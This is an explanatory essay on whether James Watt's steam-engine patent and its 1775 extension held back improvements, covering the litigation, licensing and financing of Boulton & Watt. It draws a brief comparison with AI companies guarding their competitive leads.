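# Did Watt's patent slow the progress of steam power, and what does the case imply for AI companies' leads?

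## What did Watt's patent cover, and why compare it with AI?

James Watt (1736–1819) was a Scottish instrument maker whose improved steam engine burned about a third of the coal that earlier engines needed. He patented the improvement in January 1769, Parliament extended the patent in 1775, and it expired in 1800. For most of that time his firm, Boulton & Watt of Birmingham, controlled who in Britain could build the most fuel-efficient engine available. Some economic historians think this control held back better engines, especially those driven by high-pressure steam, while others think the delay was small or had other causes. The debate is relevant to artificial intelligence because the companies that build the most advanced AI systems also try to keep their methods from rivals.

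### How the engines worked

Watt set out to improve the Newcomen engine, a pumping engine dating from 1712 that mine owners used to keep their shafts dry. A heavy beam rocked on a pivot like a seesaw, with pump rods hanging from one end and a piston from the other. The piston slid in an upright cylinder open at the top. The weight of the rods pulled their end of the beam down, which raised the piston while steam from a boiler filled the cylinder beneath it. A valve then shut off the steam, and a jet of cold water sprayed into the cylinder. The steam condensed, leaving a partial vacuum. With almost no push from the steam, atmospheric pressure then drove the piston down, lifting the rods and the mine water.

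The cold jet chilled the cylinder along with the steam, so on the next stroke much of the fresh steam condensed against the metal until the walls were hot again. This happened many times a minute. Watt came across the problem in 1763, when a professor at Glasgow College asked him to repair a model Newcomen engine that stopped after a few strokes. He measured the steam it used and found that at least three quarters was wasted. A model wastes a larger share of its steam than a full-size engine. This one was especially wasteful because its walls were about five times as thick as true scale required, according to *James Watt, Instrument Maker*, an essay on a website about the history of technology.

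According to the same essay, spraying less water into a Newcomen engine did not solve the problem. With a small jet the cylinder stayed hot, but so did the water left in it, and hot water boils readily in a partial vacuum. The new vapour pressed back against the underside of the piston and reduced the engine's power. A large jet gave a good vacuum but cooled the cylinder, so the engine burned more coal.

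Watt's solution, which he thought of on a Sunday walk in 1765, was to condense the steam in a separate vessel. He connected this separate condenser to the cylinder through a valve and kept it cold and empty of air. When the valve opened, steam rushed into the condenser and turned to water, more steam followed, and the cylinder emptied while its walls stayed hot. A small pump driven by the engine removed the water and any air that had leaked in. Watt also closed the top of the cylinder and used steam instead of cold air to press the piston down.

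The Science Museum in London and Kelly (2002), in *The Non Rotative Beam Engine*, both put the saving at two thirds of the coal. The size of the saving depends heavily on which engine is used for comparison. John Smeaton, the leading civil engineer of the day, had already refined Newcomen's design by careful measurement, and *James Watt, Instrument Maker* credits an engine that Watt put up in Cornwall in 1777 with three times the power of an ordinary Newcomen engine but only twice that of Smeaton's best.

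Engineers compared engines by their duty, the number of pounds of water an engine raised one foot for each bushel of coal it burned. Duty figures often came from people who were selling engines. Watt claimed a duty of 32 million for one London engine, a figure Kelly thinks is optimistic and possibly exaggerated.

Two later types of engine matter to the dispute, and both use the push that steam still gives as it expands. If a cylinder takes in steam for the first quarter of the stroke and the valve then shuts, the pressure falls roughly in inverse proportion to the volume, to a half at mid-stroke and a quarter at the end. For each unit of work the steam does before the valve shuts, it does about ln 4, or 1.4, units afterwards, so it does 2.4 times the work it would do without expansion. Heat losses reduce that gain, and a nineteenth-century rule of thumb put the most useful degree of expansion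 at half the square root of the steam pressure in pounds per square inch, or about twofold at 16 pounds and fivefold at 100.

Steam at higher pressure, which contemporaries called "strong steam", promised better fuel economy. A high-pressure engine uses steam well above atmospheric pressure. It can work without a condenser because the steam pushes hard enough by itself and can then escape into the air. A compound engine expands the steam in two or more cylinders in turn. Jonathan Hornblower patented one in 1781, and Watt treated it as an infringement of his own patent.

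### The specification of 1769

Watt obtained his patent on 5 January 1769 for a "method of lessening the consumption of steam and fuel in fire-engines", a fire-engine being a steam engine. He then had four months to enrol a specification, the written description of what he had invented, and did so on 29 April. He listed seven principles:

1. The cylinder must stay as hot as the steam entering it for as long as the engine runs. Watt would wrap it in wood or another poor conductor, surround it with steam or other hot bodies, and let nothing colder than the steam touch it.
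2. In engines that work wholly or partly by condensation, the steam condenses in vessels distinct from the cylinder, which Watt called condensers. These must be at least as cold as the surrounding air.
3. Pumps, worked by the engine or otherwise, draw out any air or vapour that the condenser fails to condense.
4. In many engines Watt meant the "expansive force of steam" to push the piston, as the atmosphere did in common engines. Where cold water was scarce, an engine could run "by this force of steam only" and release its used steam into the open air.
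5. For rotary motion, steam drives weights around hollow rings mounted on an axle like a mill wheel, with valves that let them pass in one direction only.
6. In some cases cold merely shrinks the steam without turning it to water, and the engine works by alternate expansion and contraction.
7. Oil, wax, animal fat, or mercury and other liquid metals replace water in sealing the piston and other parts.

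The second and third principles are the invention that made Watt famous. The fourth outlines, in one sentence, an engine that works by steam pressure without a condenser. Whether that sentence kept anyone from building such an engine is among the most disputed points in the case. Kelly notes that Watt expressly excluded from the patent the older, pistonless type of engine invented by Thomas Savery, because William Blakey had patented an improved version in 1766.

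The sentence about open air became broader during drafting. Muirhead's *The Life of James Watt* includes a February 1769 letter in which Watt's friend William Small, a Birmingham physician, sent him a draft that Small had prepared with the manufacturer Matthew Boulton, Watt's future partner. That draft mentions discharging steam into the atmosphere only under rotary engines. By April, Watt had moved this provision into the passage on pistons, where it applied to engines in general.

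Small and Boulton also advised Watt to leave out drawings and descriptions of particular machinery, and to state his principles "as generally as possible" to guard against piracy. Small thought a skilful mechanic could still build the engine from such a text, and that Watt had no duty to "teach every blockhead in the nation to construct masterly engines". Watt took the advice and enrolled no plans or mechanical detail, according to *William Symington and James Watt's Patent*, a web history of a rival engineer. The engineer John Farey, whose 1827 treatise became a standard work on the steam engine, thought the judges who later upheld the patent should have struck it down because of this omission.

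### The Act of 1775

English patents lasted fourteen years, so Watt's 1769 patent would have run out in January 1783. He spent the first six years struggling to make a full-sized engine work and had his first real success only in late 1774. In February 1775 he asked Parliament for more time, arguing that the invention had not yet repaid him and that improving it would take more money. The resulting Act received royal assent on 22 May 1775 and gave him the sole right to his engines for twenty-five years, to 1800. It also covered more territory than the 1769 patent, which had applied only to England, Wales and the border town of Berwick.

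The statesman Edmund Burke opposed the bill, but not in the way the popular story claims. In that story, he denounced it in the Commons in the name of liberty and lost the vote. Johnson (2016), in *The Myth of Mr Burke and Mr Watt*, traces the story through several histories, including the first page of *Against Intellectual Monopoly* (2008), an attack on patents by the economists Boldrin and Levine, and finds no support for most of it. In April 1775 Burke wrote to a constituent that the bill had at first seemed to him "very exceptionable", though amendments had since met most of his objections. In December he assured Richard Champion, his closest ally in Bristol, that he had attended a private meeting at General Conway's to prepare opposition on the city's behalf.

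However, no record shows Burke speaking on the bill, and the Commons never held a counted vote on it. The only detailed newspaper report of a debate names Conway and Lord Clare as the speakers against it, and Johnson thinks Conway led the opposition. A Mr Blakey, presumably the holder of the 1766 patent, petitioned against the bill and then suddenly withdrew. Watt told his father that "many of the most powerfull people in the house of Commons" had opposed him.

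Burke probably wasn't acting on principle either. He represented Bristol, where mine owners stood to pay for Watt's engines, and in the same session he worked hard to extend Champion's porcelain patent. Johnson also reports that the House rejected an amendment that would have weakened Watt's exclusivity by imposing a sort of compulsory licence, a duty to let others use the invention on set terms.

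### Patents, secrets and the bargain between them

Burke defended patents in his notes for a speech on Champion's bill. He wrote that a monopoly in the bad sense turns to private profit something that was common before, whereas a patent compels the inventor to reveal the discovery and so "makes that common which was private before". The public gives up its freedom to use the invention for some years, and in exchange it learns how the invention works and may use it freely once the term ends.

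English judges came to state the bargain in much the same way. Bottomley (2016), in *The British patent system during the Industrial Revolution, 1700-1852*, disputes the older view that the courts of the time were hostile to patentees, and finds the idea of a contract between inventor and public throughout the legal record from the 1780s, when that record improves. In *Rex v. Arkwright* (1785), which concerned the cotton-spinning pioneer Richard Arkwright, Justice Buller called it settled law that a patentee must "disclose his secret" and describe the invention so "that others may be taught by it". Courts often annulled patents with inadequate specifications. Anyone could read the enrolled specifications in London for a small fee, and Boulton complained to the Board of Trade in 1785 that foreigners were doing so.

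Watt knew well before the Arkwright case that an unclear specification could defeat a patent. In a 1769 letter that Bottomley quotes, he told Small that he had added descriptions and drawings because he had heard of this happening to others. Bottomley offers the letter as evidence of how seriously inventors took their duty to disclose their inventions in return for a patent. But the version Watt enrolled had no drawings, which suggests that he came to worry more about imitators than about an unclear specification.

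A trade secret involves no such exchange. The owner does not publish the invention and relies on locked doors, loyal staff and contracts to protect it. A secret can last indefinitely, but it gives the owner no right against a rival who works out the same thing independently, whereas a patent binds even that rival until it expires.

### The comparison with AI companies

A frontier AI company trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Its lead is the time a rival needs to match its current capability, so if a competitor will match its best model in nine months, the lead is nine months. Lead preservation means deliberate effort to keep rivals from closing that gap, whether by secrecy, by restricting who may use a model, or by law. It does not include staying ahead by working faster or spending more. AI companies rely on secrecy far more than on patents, so legally their position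 is closer to that of a workshop with a hidden process than to Watt's.

Christian Catalini, a research scientist at the MIT Sloan School of Management, compares AI with steam power in a guest essay for the newsletter *Forward Future*. He writes that Boulton & Watt controlled their design under a patent monopoly for decades, yet enormous value went to the industries that used steam power: yarn prices collapsed, and by 1830 cotton goods made up about half the value of British domestic exports. He expects something similar in AI, because models are hard to protect and easy to learn from. He argues that a leading company can charge for the best model only while it stays far enough ahead, except in fields such as medicine, where a patent can turn a tiny lead into a right to exclude others.

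Catalini's argument is about who earns the money. An inventor might capture a small share of the gains and still delay them for everyone by refusing licences, so the export figures cannot show whether steam power would have advanced faster without the patent. That leaves two questions. Did Watt's exclusive right slow the improvement and spread of steam engines, and would AI companies slow the spread of AI capabilities in the same way by preserving their leads? And how would preserving those leads affect the pace of AI safety work? A lead might give a company time to test a model before rivals catch up, but the secrecy that protects the lead might keep outside researchers from studying the company's systems.

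## How did Boulton and Watt use the patent against rivals?

For most of the patent's life, Boulton & Watt sold designs and permission to use them, and left the buyer to put the engine together. Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, describes the usual contract with a Cornish mine. The firm supplied drawings, supervised construction and provided a few critical parts, such as some of the valves, at cost. The mine bought the other parts elsewhere and built the engine house. Boulton & Watt profited from a yearly royalty equal to one third of what the mine saved on coal compared with a Newcomen engine doing the same work.

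### What a mine paid

Suppose a mine's Newcomen engine has a duty of 9 million and burns 1,000 tons of coal a year. A Watt engine with a duty of 18 million does the same pumping on 500 tons. The mine pays the firm the value of about 167 of the 500 tons saved and keeps the value of the other 333. These duties are realistic. Nuvolari gives 7 to 10 million for the Newcomen engine as Smeaton improved it, 18 million for Watt's early pumping engines and 26 million for his later ones. At 26 million the mine would burn about 346 tons, pay the firm the value of 218 and keep the value of 436.

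The royalty under this bargain depended on how much coal a Newcomen engine would have burned to do the same work, which nobody could measure. If a Watt engine burns C tons, and W and N are the duties of the Watt and Newcomen engines, the royalty in tons of coal is (C/3) × (W/N − 1). For the engine above, which burns 500 tons, the mine owes the value of 133 tons if the two sides assume a Newcomen duty of 10 million. If they assume 7 million, it owes the value of 262 tons, almost twice as much for the same work.

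Aizenman, in *Persons of Skill and Matters of Opinion*, an Oxford thesis on expert witnesses in early patent trials, notes that coal savings were hardest to calculate when a Watt engine did not replace an older one, because the mine had no earlier coal bills for comparison. An engine's efficiency also varied with its upkeep, the quality of its parts and its builders' skill.

The offer was much weaker where coal was cheap. A mine's gain rises and falls with the price of coal, while the extra cost of a Watt engine stays the same. Suppose, using invented prices, that a Watt engine costs £1,000 more than a Newcomen engine. With coal at £1 a ton, the mine in the first example keeps £333 a year and recovers the extra cost in three years. With coal at four shillings (a fifth of a pound), it keeps £67 a year and takes fifteen years to recover the cost. Collieries burned their own coal, and Newcomen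 engines were sturdy and cost almost nothing to maintain, so many collieries had little reason to change. Aizenman puts the firm's share of the British steam engine market at no more than 22 per cent.

Because the firm earned more when its engines worked well, the royalty gave it a reason to supply good parts and employ able builders, which benefited buyers. According to Aizenman, who relies heavily on Bottomley's archival work, royalties also brought in £36,346 from 1778 to 1785, while the firm made £33,992 on manufactured goods from 1778 to 1784. From 1795 to 1800 it took £42,273 in licence fees and only £5,716 from manufacturing.

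The economists Boldrin and Levine, writing for Mises Daily, say the firm mostly collected royalties and did not really begin to manufacture engines until its patents expired. That fits the later figures much better than the earlier ones, which show goods bringing in nearly as much as royalties. The earlier figures are also hard to reconcile with Nuvolari's statement that the firm made no profit on the parts it supplied to mines, though they may include other goods. Royalties became more important over time, and by the 1790s most of the firm's income depended on the patent.

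### Why the Cornish mine owners came to resent it

Cornwall was the obvious first market because its copper and tin mines were deep and wet, and their coal came by sea from Wales. The mine owners, known in Cornwall as adventurers, sent a deputation to see Watt's first successful large engine. According to Pole's *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844), the deputation reported favourably on the fuel it saved, and orders soon followed. Watt put up a small engine near Chacewater in about 1776 and three larger ones in 1777. By 1801 the firm had erected 49 pumping engines in the county. Nuvolari quotes the historian Jennifer Tann's estimate that Cornish engines made up more than 40 per cent of the firm's business between 1777 and 1782.

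Minor Victorian Writers' *Boulton and Watt (IV.)* describes one mine that distrusted Watt's engine and put up another Newcomen engine instead. It also presents jealousy as a natural reaction for Jonathan Hornblower, an engineer whose father had come to Cornwall to build Newcomen engines, since Watt's success would end his trade. Two of Hornblower's sons became Watt's best-known opponents.

The adventurers at first accepted the royalty readily, because it cost them nothing until they saved coal. According to Nuvolari, they later thought it oppressive, partly because a mine pumped the most water in winter, so its largest payments fell in the months when it produced the least ore. The owners also learned how much they owed only after the payment had fallen due. Another grievance by the late eighteenth century was that, in Nuvolari's account, Boulton & Watt refused to license the condenser to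 several Cornish engineers who were working on improvements of their own.

The firm could not easily afford to lose these customers. "There is no other Cornwall to be found," one correspondent wrote in a letter from the early 1780s, printed in Smiles's *Lives of Boulton and Watt*, before suggesting mills as the most likely new market. Boulton also had money on the other side of the bargain, because he held shares in Cornish mines and in the Copper Mining Company, according to Minor Victorian Writers' *Boulton and Watt (VI.)*. Even so, some adventurers stopped arguing about the size of the royalty and began to challenge the patent itself, hiring local engineers to build engines with separate condensers and paying Boulton & Watt nothing.

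### The pirates

Watt called such engines "pirate" engines. They were not confined to Cornwall, and his own suppliers built some of them. In December 1790 he complained to the chemist Joseph Black about John Wilkinson and William Reynolds, two ironmasters who had been essential to the production of his engines. He wrote that Wilkinson acted openly for his own interest, while Reynolds acted from "a purer motive", the public good and a wish to prevent "our being paid for our merits more than we deserve". Watt waited almost five years before giving his lawyer, Ambrose Weston, a list of Wilkinson's unlicensed engines. By then Wilkinson had built about thirty-five, the first in February 1787.

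The firm learned about the pirates by spying on them. Aizenman reports that two of its most trusted employees, John Southern and William Murdock, peered over walls and slipped into workshops. In 1791 the engineer John Rennie examined an engine that William Symington had built at the Wanlockhead lead mines in Scotland. A report that *William Symington and James Watt's Patent* attributes to Rennie describes a trial in which, at an equal number of strokes, the mine's Watt engine burned fifteen loads of coal in twelve hours and Symington's burned not quite seven.

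Boulton & Watt never sued Symington. Watt told his son in January 1796 that the infringement "was not so clear" and that Symington's engines were bad and very expensive, which is hard to reconcile with the report from Wanlockhead. In the same letter he warned against "making too free with injunctions" and advised leaving "small pirates" alone. An injunction was a Court of Chancery order to stop building or using an engine, which the firm could obtain without facing a jury. Threats and injunctions suited Watt because he doubted that his specification, which gave so little detail, would survive a trial.

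### Boulton and Watt v. Bull

When the partners finally went to court, they chose larger targets. Edward Bull had erected engines for them before starting his own business in Cornwall. He and the younger Richard Trevithick built engines that needed no great beam because the cylinder sat upside down over the mine shaft and the piston worked the pump rods directly. These engines still condensed their steam in a separate vessel. In November 1792 Watt asked his Cornish agent to have a model of Bull's engine made, so that witnesses could show a jury what Bull had copied.

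The case came before the Court of Common Pleas in June 1793. The jury found for Boulton & Watt, but the judges still had to decide whether the patent was legally valid. Bull's side argued that Watt had patented a principle, which belongs to everyone, and had not described a machine that others could build. Serjeant James Adair, Boulton & Watt's barrister, answered that a mechanic who knew the Newcomen engine could work from the specification, and that a patentee was not obliged to teach "any blockhead". Adair was repeating, almost word for word, the advice William Small had given Watt in 1769.

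In May 1795 the four judges divided equally. Justice Heath held that nobody could patent a mere principle, and Justice Buller, who had presided over Arkwright's defeat ten years earlier, also thought the patent invalid. Chief Justice Eyre agreed that a bare principle could not support a patent, but thought that a principle embodied in physical things so that it acted and produced effects could, and that Watt had done this. Justice Rooke considered the word "principle" ambiguous and would uphold any specification that described the invention intelligibly, whatever the patentee called it. Bottomley quotes Eyre as saying that the public benefits of such improvements were "beyond all calculation important to a commercial country".

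The court split two to two and gave no ruling, which left the jury's verdict unresolved. The Chancery injunctions remained in force, but the firm's rivals knew that two senior judges thought the patent invalid.

### Hornblower and Maberly v. Boulton and Watt

The second case concerned Jabez Hornblower, whose brother Jonathan had patented the compound engine, and Jabez's partner Stephen Maberly. They were building engines under a 1791 patent in the name of Isaac Manwaring, a saw maker. The design failed until they added features of Watt's engine, which they had allegedly learned from a former employee at Soho, the firm's works near Birmingham.

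Maberly soon offered to pay the fees on any engine he built in future if the firm charged him nothing for those he had already built. Boulton wanted to accept. He wrote to Weston on 16 October 1796 that he was "staggered" to think how much harm a defeat might do, and he suggested giving up a little to Maberly to end the suit.

James Watt junior had already made the opposite case. In a paper of 5 October he listed six reasons for accepting Maberly's terms and six against. Accepting would avoid the anxiety and expense of a trial, but it would "flatter" future infringers "with the hope of impunity" and offend customers who had paid in full. He listed only arguments in favour of going to trial, chief among them the quality of the witnesses his father could call. Weston agreed with him, and the firm refused the offer.

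The jury heard the case in London in December 1796. Watt had wanted City merchants on the jury, probably because they paid him no royalties and had no grudge against him. His lawyers argued that he alone had invented the separate condenser, that a competent mechanic could build the engine from the specification, and that Hornblower and Maberly had copied it. The defence replied that Watt had not given the proportions of the parts, and that an ordinary engineer could not be expected to know them.

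The most striking evidence came from John Robison, professor of natural philosophy at Edinburgh and an old friend of Watt. Watt had offered him £100 to make the journey. On the stand, Robison took from his pocket a drawing about twenty-six years old. He said that in Russia he had read a short report of Watt's invention aloud to a man named Model, who immediately sketched an engine with a separate condenser. He added that the report had revealed even less than the specification did.

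Watt thought the drawing had a considerable effect on the judge and jury, though he admitted privately that it was probably "not strictly legal evidence". It was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because nobody ever built Model's engine. The sketch showed only that a clever man could grasp the idea quickly. Watt had learned in the six years after 1769 that turning the idea into a working machine was much harder.

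The jury found for Boulton & Watt. Hornblower and Maberly then brought a writ of error, asking a higher court to review the legal basis of the judgment. On 25 January 1799 all four judges of the Court of King's Bench upheld the patent. They treated it as covering a manufacture, meaning a made thing, which the law allowed inventors to patent. Chief Justice Lord Kenyon agreed, although he said he was "not one of those who greatly favour patents". According to Bottomley, Kenyon conceded that the public benefited from patents, and from this one in particular, but thought that on balance "great oppression is practised on inferior mechanics".

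The judgment settled that the patent, which had little more than a year left to run, was valid. But Bull's engine and Hornblower and Maberly's both had separate condensers, so neither case tested Watt's sentence about engines that ran on the force of steam alone and released the steam into the air. A builder of such an engine in the 1790s could not have known from these rulings whether the patent covered it.

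The litigation cost the partners about £10,000 over seven years, roughly a fifth of their licensing income in that time. Weston later estimated that the threat of a suit had brought in £40,000. As a lawyer, he was estimating the value of his own services, but even half that sum would have covered the costs. Jabez Hornblower went bankrupt and spent time in a debtors' prison.

### Did the firm refuse licences?

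Nuvolari argues that Boulton & Watt not only defended their income with the patent but also used it as a blocking patent, stopping other inventors from using their own improvements when these depended on Watt's invention. His example is Jonathan Hornblower's compound engine of 1781, which needed a separate condenser to work well. In his account, the firm would not license the condenser, and its opposition kept Hornblower from perfecting his engine. Engineers have disputed the engine's merits ever since.

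Bottomley (2021), in *Did James Watt's Patent(s) Really Delay the Industrial Revolution?*, uses new archival material to reject this. He finds that Boulton and Watt were reluctant to sue and ultimately willing to license their technology. He calls the condenser an almost ideal example of how patents encourage inventors to develop and sell new technology.

There is strong evidence that Boulton and Watt were reluctant to sue. They brought no patent case to trial until 1793, although Watt knew of infringements well before then, and Boulton was still trying to settle two months before the trial of 1796. But much of this reluctance came from fear that a defeat would free every customer from the royalty at once. Their threats could still deter rivals who feared a trial more than they did. We can therefore infer little from their reluctance about how many engineers gave up an idea after a letter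 from Weston.

The evidence on licensing is more mixed. Watt told Robison in 1796 that most of the pirates had "submitted to our demands", which suggests that many of them settled. Bottomley notes that most patent disputes at the time ended before they reached court, often with the patentee granting a licence. Yet the firm turned down Maberly's offer to pay for future engines, though it had a reason to refuse because he wanted to pay nothing for past ones.

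Both historians could be right, because the word "licence" covers different kinds of agreement. The firm's whole business was licensing mine owners, and it also agreed terms with some builders who had copied the condenser. An engineer like Jonathan Hornblower wanted permission to combine the condenser with an invention of his own and sell the result in competition with Watt. The firm could have licensed the first two groups and still refused the third. It may also have changed its position over time, since Bottomley's "ultimately" is consistent with a refusal in the 1780s and a settlement in the 1790s.

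The price of a licence matters as much as the offer of one. Suppose Boulton & Watt had charged a rival by the rule the firm used for mines, and the rival's improvement raised an engine's duty from 18 to 26 million. In the earlier example, the royalty would rise from the value of 167 tons a year to that of 218. The engine's owner would pay Boulton & Watt for 51 more tons a year because of the rival's work, and the rival could charge that much less for his improvement. An offer on those terms would count as willingness to license but would still discourage improvement.

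Letters could settle most of this if they recorded who asked for a licence, when they asked, what they wanted to build and what the firm demanded. Requests from engineers with improvements of their own matter most, and Nuvolari names only one such engineer, Jonathan Hornblower.

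## Did the 1775 extension pay for the engine's development?

Even if the patent hampered Watt's rivals, a defender can argue that without it they would have had no good engine to copy. Bottomley sets out the usual form of this argument, which comes from the economist Douglass North. An invention costs a lot to develop and little to imitate. Imitators, who don't pay for development, can charge prices too low for the inventor to recover that cost, so few people will invest in inventions unless the law keeps imitators out for a time. Applied to Watt, the argument is that the engine still needed a lot of money in 1775 and that nobody would have supplied it without a longer patent.

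### Who paid before 1775

By 1767 Watt owed about £1,000 for his experiments. John Roebuck, an industrialist who had leased coal mines in Scotland and needed powerful pumps to drain them, took over the debt. According to Grace's Guide, an online reference on British industrial history, he also agreed to pay for the patent and further experiments, and received two thirds of the invention in return.

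In 1769 Watt was building a trial engine with an 18-inch cylinder at Kinneil in Scotland, and Roebuck was looking for another backer. Boulton turned down the terms he was offered, partly because he was short of cash. The Hopkin Thomas Project's *Capital and Labour*, a history of industrial finance, reports that he told Roebuck's side the proposal had come after he had committed nearly all his money. He also disliked the plan. In a letter that Smiles prints, he told Watt that it was not worth his while to make engines "for three counties only", but well worth making them "for all the world". He wanted to build a factory beside his own, with special tools and trained workmen, where he thought the engine could be made 20 per cent more cheaply than by scattered engineers, and far more accurately.

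Roebuck's finances collapsed a few years later. He owed Boulton's firm £1,200, and Boulton took over his share of the patent to settle the debt. Boulton also paid £1,000 to Roebuck's creditors, so the share cost him £2,200. Dilanchian, reviewing a book by William Rosen, says Roebuck had spent £3,000 on the invention and that another £10,000 was thought necessary. The money spent had produced one experimental engine, which worked well at Boulton's Soho works in November 1774.

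### Borrowing against the patent

Boulton hesitated to go further because the patent had eight years left and experiments might use up some of them. Imitators were also a danger, since a workman at the Carron ironworks had already stolen drawings of the Kinneil engine and sold them. Smiles reports that Boulton would not risk his capital on tools and buildings without a much longer patent term.

After Parliament granted the extension, Boulton and Watt formed a partnership for its full twenty-five years. A biography of Watt on the website IntraText gives the terms. Boulton held two thirds of the patent, paid for all past and future experiments without charging interest, and supplied the capital for manufacture. Watt drew £330 a year until the business made a profit.

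Bloomfield Colliery, one of the first customers, paid the full £2,000 cost of erecting its engine. The Hopkin Thomas Project attributes this arrangement, and the accompanying royalty, to a shortage of capital. The partners could not afford a large works or stocks of material, so they let customers pay for the engines and waited for their own return. Meanwhile, they had to fund a new forge, an engine shop, travel and wages.

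Boulton had married into a fortune of £28,000, and sold an estate that came with it for £15,000. The writer Thomas Day lent him £3,000 at 4 per cent. By 1780 he owed £14,000 to the London bank Lowe, Vere & Company. But Watt reported in July 1778 that nobody he had talked to in Cornwall would advance even £500 on the engine.

The best evidence that the extension helped the partners to borrow is a private letter from a merchant named Wiss, whom Boulton asked for £7,000 in late 1778 in return for a yearly payment. Wiss wanted the income of particular engines assigned to him "until the end of your privilege", with others substituted if those stopped working, so the remaining life of the patent was in effect his security. The Act let Boulton offer him twenty-one years of royalties, instead of the roughly four that the original patent would have left. Unlike the partners when they petitioned Parliament,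 Wiss had no interest in defending the patent.

Boulton's debts also came from his hardware firm, which lost £11,000 on a capital of £20,000 between 1762 and 1780. Watt noted in 1782 that Boulton's advances had gone "promiscuously" to experiments and ordinary trade, so any total for the engine's development is an estimate.

### When the money came back

At the end of 1781 the partners had to borrow from the hardware firm to pay their workmen. Smiles reports that in 1782 Boulton calculated the royalties due on the pumping engines already built at £4,320 a year, and expected about £9,000 once those under construction were finished. The Hopkin Thomas Project gives similar figures, also from 1782, of £3,724 in net income and £9,878 if every engine had been at work. It does not say that these are annual, but their similarity to Boulton's figures suggests that they are.

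In May 1783 Boulton used the engine firm's money to pay off £10,000 of his bank debt, though he still owed the bank more than £8,000. Watt stopped drawing his £330 in 1785, and the firm credited him with £4,000 in 1787.

Boldrin and Levine cite an estimate that the enterprise had broken even by 1783. That date is reasonable if breaking even means that royalties had begun to cover current costs. Recovering everything Roebuck and Boulton had spent since 1767 must have taken longer, and Watt's income suggests a date between 1785 and 1787.

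The repayment came largely from Cornwall. The economic historian O'Sullivan (2021), in *Power & Profit*, uses the firm's archive to show that Cornish royalties peaked at £9,241 in 1786, below the £12,000 Boulton had predicted. They then fell fairly steadily, and the firm had to take legal action to collect what the mines owed for the 1790s.

O'Sullivan thinks historians have dismissed the mine owners' complaints too easily. At one engine in the Poldice mine, the royalty under the firm's tables came to 80 to 100 per cent of what the mine spent on coal in 1785 and 1786. The tables based the royalty on the coal saved compared with Newcomen engines, which would have burned three to four times as much. The mine would have closed rather than run such engines, so much of the coal counted as saved was coal the owners would never have bought. The partners granted reductions, and Poldice paid less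 than the tables required, but by 1787 every major Cornish mine except one was making large losses.

### If the patent had lapsed in 1783

Without the Act, anyone in England could have used the separate condenser from January 1783. By then Watt's pumping engine was an established product. Smiles counts twenty-one of them in Cornwall in December 1782 and only one Newcomen engine still working there.

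The engine that drove factories was much less advanced. A pumping engine only has to pull, but a mill needs steady rotation. Watt's solution involved several inventions, most of which *Industrial Revolution*, an online history, dates as follows:

| Year | Invention | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1781 | Sun-and-planet gear | Turned the beam's rocking into rotation |
| 1782 | Double-acting engine | Let steam drive the piston on both strokes |
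| 1784 | Parallel motion | Joined a piston rod moving in a straight line to a beam end moving in an arc, so that the rod could push as well as pull |
| 1788 | Governor | Used spinning balls to close the steam valve when the engine ran too fast |

Watt needed the sun-and-planet gear partly because James Pickard held a patent on combining a crank with a flywheel. Boldrin and Levine point out that Boulton & Watt changed to the simpler crank in 1794, after Pickard's patent expired. The firm's first rotary engine for a customer drove a corn mill for the ironmaster William Reynolds at the end of 1782, so nearly all its rotary business came after the original patent would have lapsed.

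Watt might have developed these inventions without the extension. He patented the gear, the double-acting engine and the parallel motion separately, each for fourteen years. Those patents would have protected him into the later 1790s even if the condenser patent had expired in 1783.

The partners' letters also show how much they worried about competition. In September 1782 Watt heard that someone in Birmingham had built an imitation of his rotary engine, and wrote, "Surely the Devil of Rotations is afoot!" Boulton advised him to hire one or two good workmen, at perhaps £100 a year, to keep "the start that we now have of all others".

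On the other hand, rotary engines did not pay at first. Watt expected no more than £20 a year from Reynolds's mill. In June 1784 he asked Boulton to take no more rotary orders until 1785, because each engine took twice the trouble of a pumping engine and generally paid half as much. Royalties on pumping engines kept the firm going while Watt worked on the new designs. If those royalties had ended in January 1783, when the bank was still owed more than £10,000, the firm might well have failed. The pumping engine would have survived, because other builders already knew how to make it. Watt's rotary engine might have come later, or someone else might have built one first.

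### Did the partners need twenty-five years?

Boldrin and Levine object that the extension could not have encouraged Watt to invent the condenser, because he had already invented it. The idea was indeed ten years old in 1775, but the usual reply is that it still had to be made into a product. John Smeaton admired the engine when he saw it at Soho, but he predicted that it would fail because he thought no workmen could make it in quantity. To succeed, Boulton and Watt needed trained erectors, years of credit and accurately bored cylinders, which Wilkinson supplied with a new machine.

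The reply is a good case for some extension, but it does not explain why the partners needed one that lasted until 1800. The lawyer Alexander Wedderburn, whom Watt consulted, recommended that he surrender the old patent and take out a new one, which would have lasted the usual fourteen years and expired in 1789. Others told Watt that an Act would be better and also cheaper, at £110 against £130. The Act brought his total protection to thirty-one years. Adam Smith, who disliked almost every other kind of monopoly, had called a fourteen-year monopoly for inventors about as fair a reward as anyone could devise, since a useless invention would earn nothing from it.

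A rough calculation shows how much the extra years were worth to an investor. Suppose that royalties began in 1780 and stayed level, and discount later payments at 5 per cent a year, the highest rate of interest the law allowed. A new patent ending in 1789 would then be worth 57 per cent as much as one ending in 1800, and the original patent, ending in 1783, only 22 per cent. At 10 per cent, which is more realistic for so risky a venture, the figures are 68 and 29 per cent. Actual royalties rose during the 1780s, so this understates the value of the later years. Even so, the original patent offered an investor little, but a new one would have offered more than half of what the Act gave.

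The venture had probably repaid its backers by 1789, but Boulton could not have known in 1775 that it would. Roebuck had already lost his money on the same engine. An investor who expects some ventures to fail needs the successful ones to return more than they cost, so breaking even by 1789 does not by itself show that the Act was too generous. It does mean that the royalties of the 1790s were profit.

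The economist Frederic Scherer, who generally supports patents, reached a mixed verdict on the venture. He thought that without a patent Boulton and Watt could not have collected royalties and would have had to earn money by making and servicing engines. That resembles the plan in Boulton's 1769 letter, which relied on better tools and workmanship. But Boulton had refused to join when the offer covered only three counties, so the size of the territory also mattered to him.

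Scherer was more critical of the firm's later conduct. He concluded that its lawsuits in the 1790s did not directly prompt further technical progress, and that its refusal to license other engine makers "clearly retarded the development and introduction of improvements". The evidence on refusals is weaker than "clearly" suggests, since Bottomley finds that the partners were eventually willing to license. Scherer's point about the lawsuits is stronger, because by 1793 the firm was defending income from an engine it had developed long before.

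### Trade after 1800

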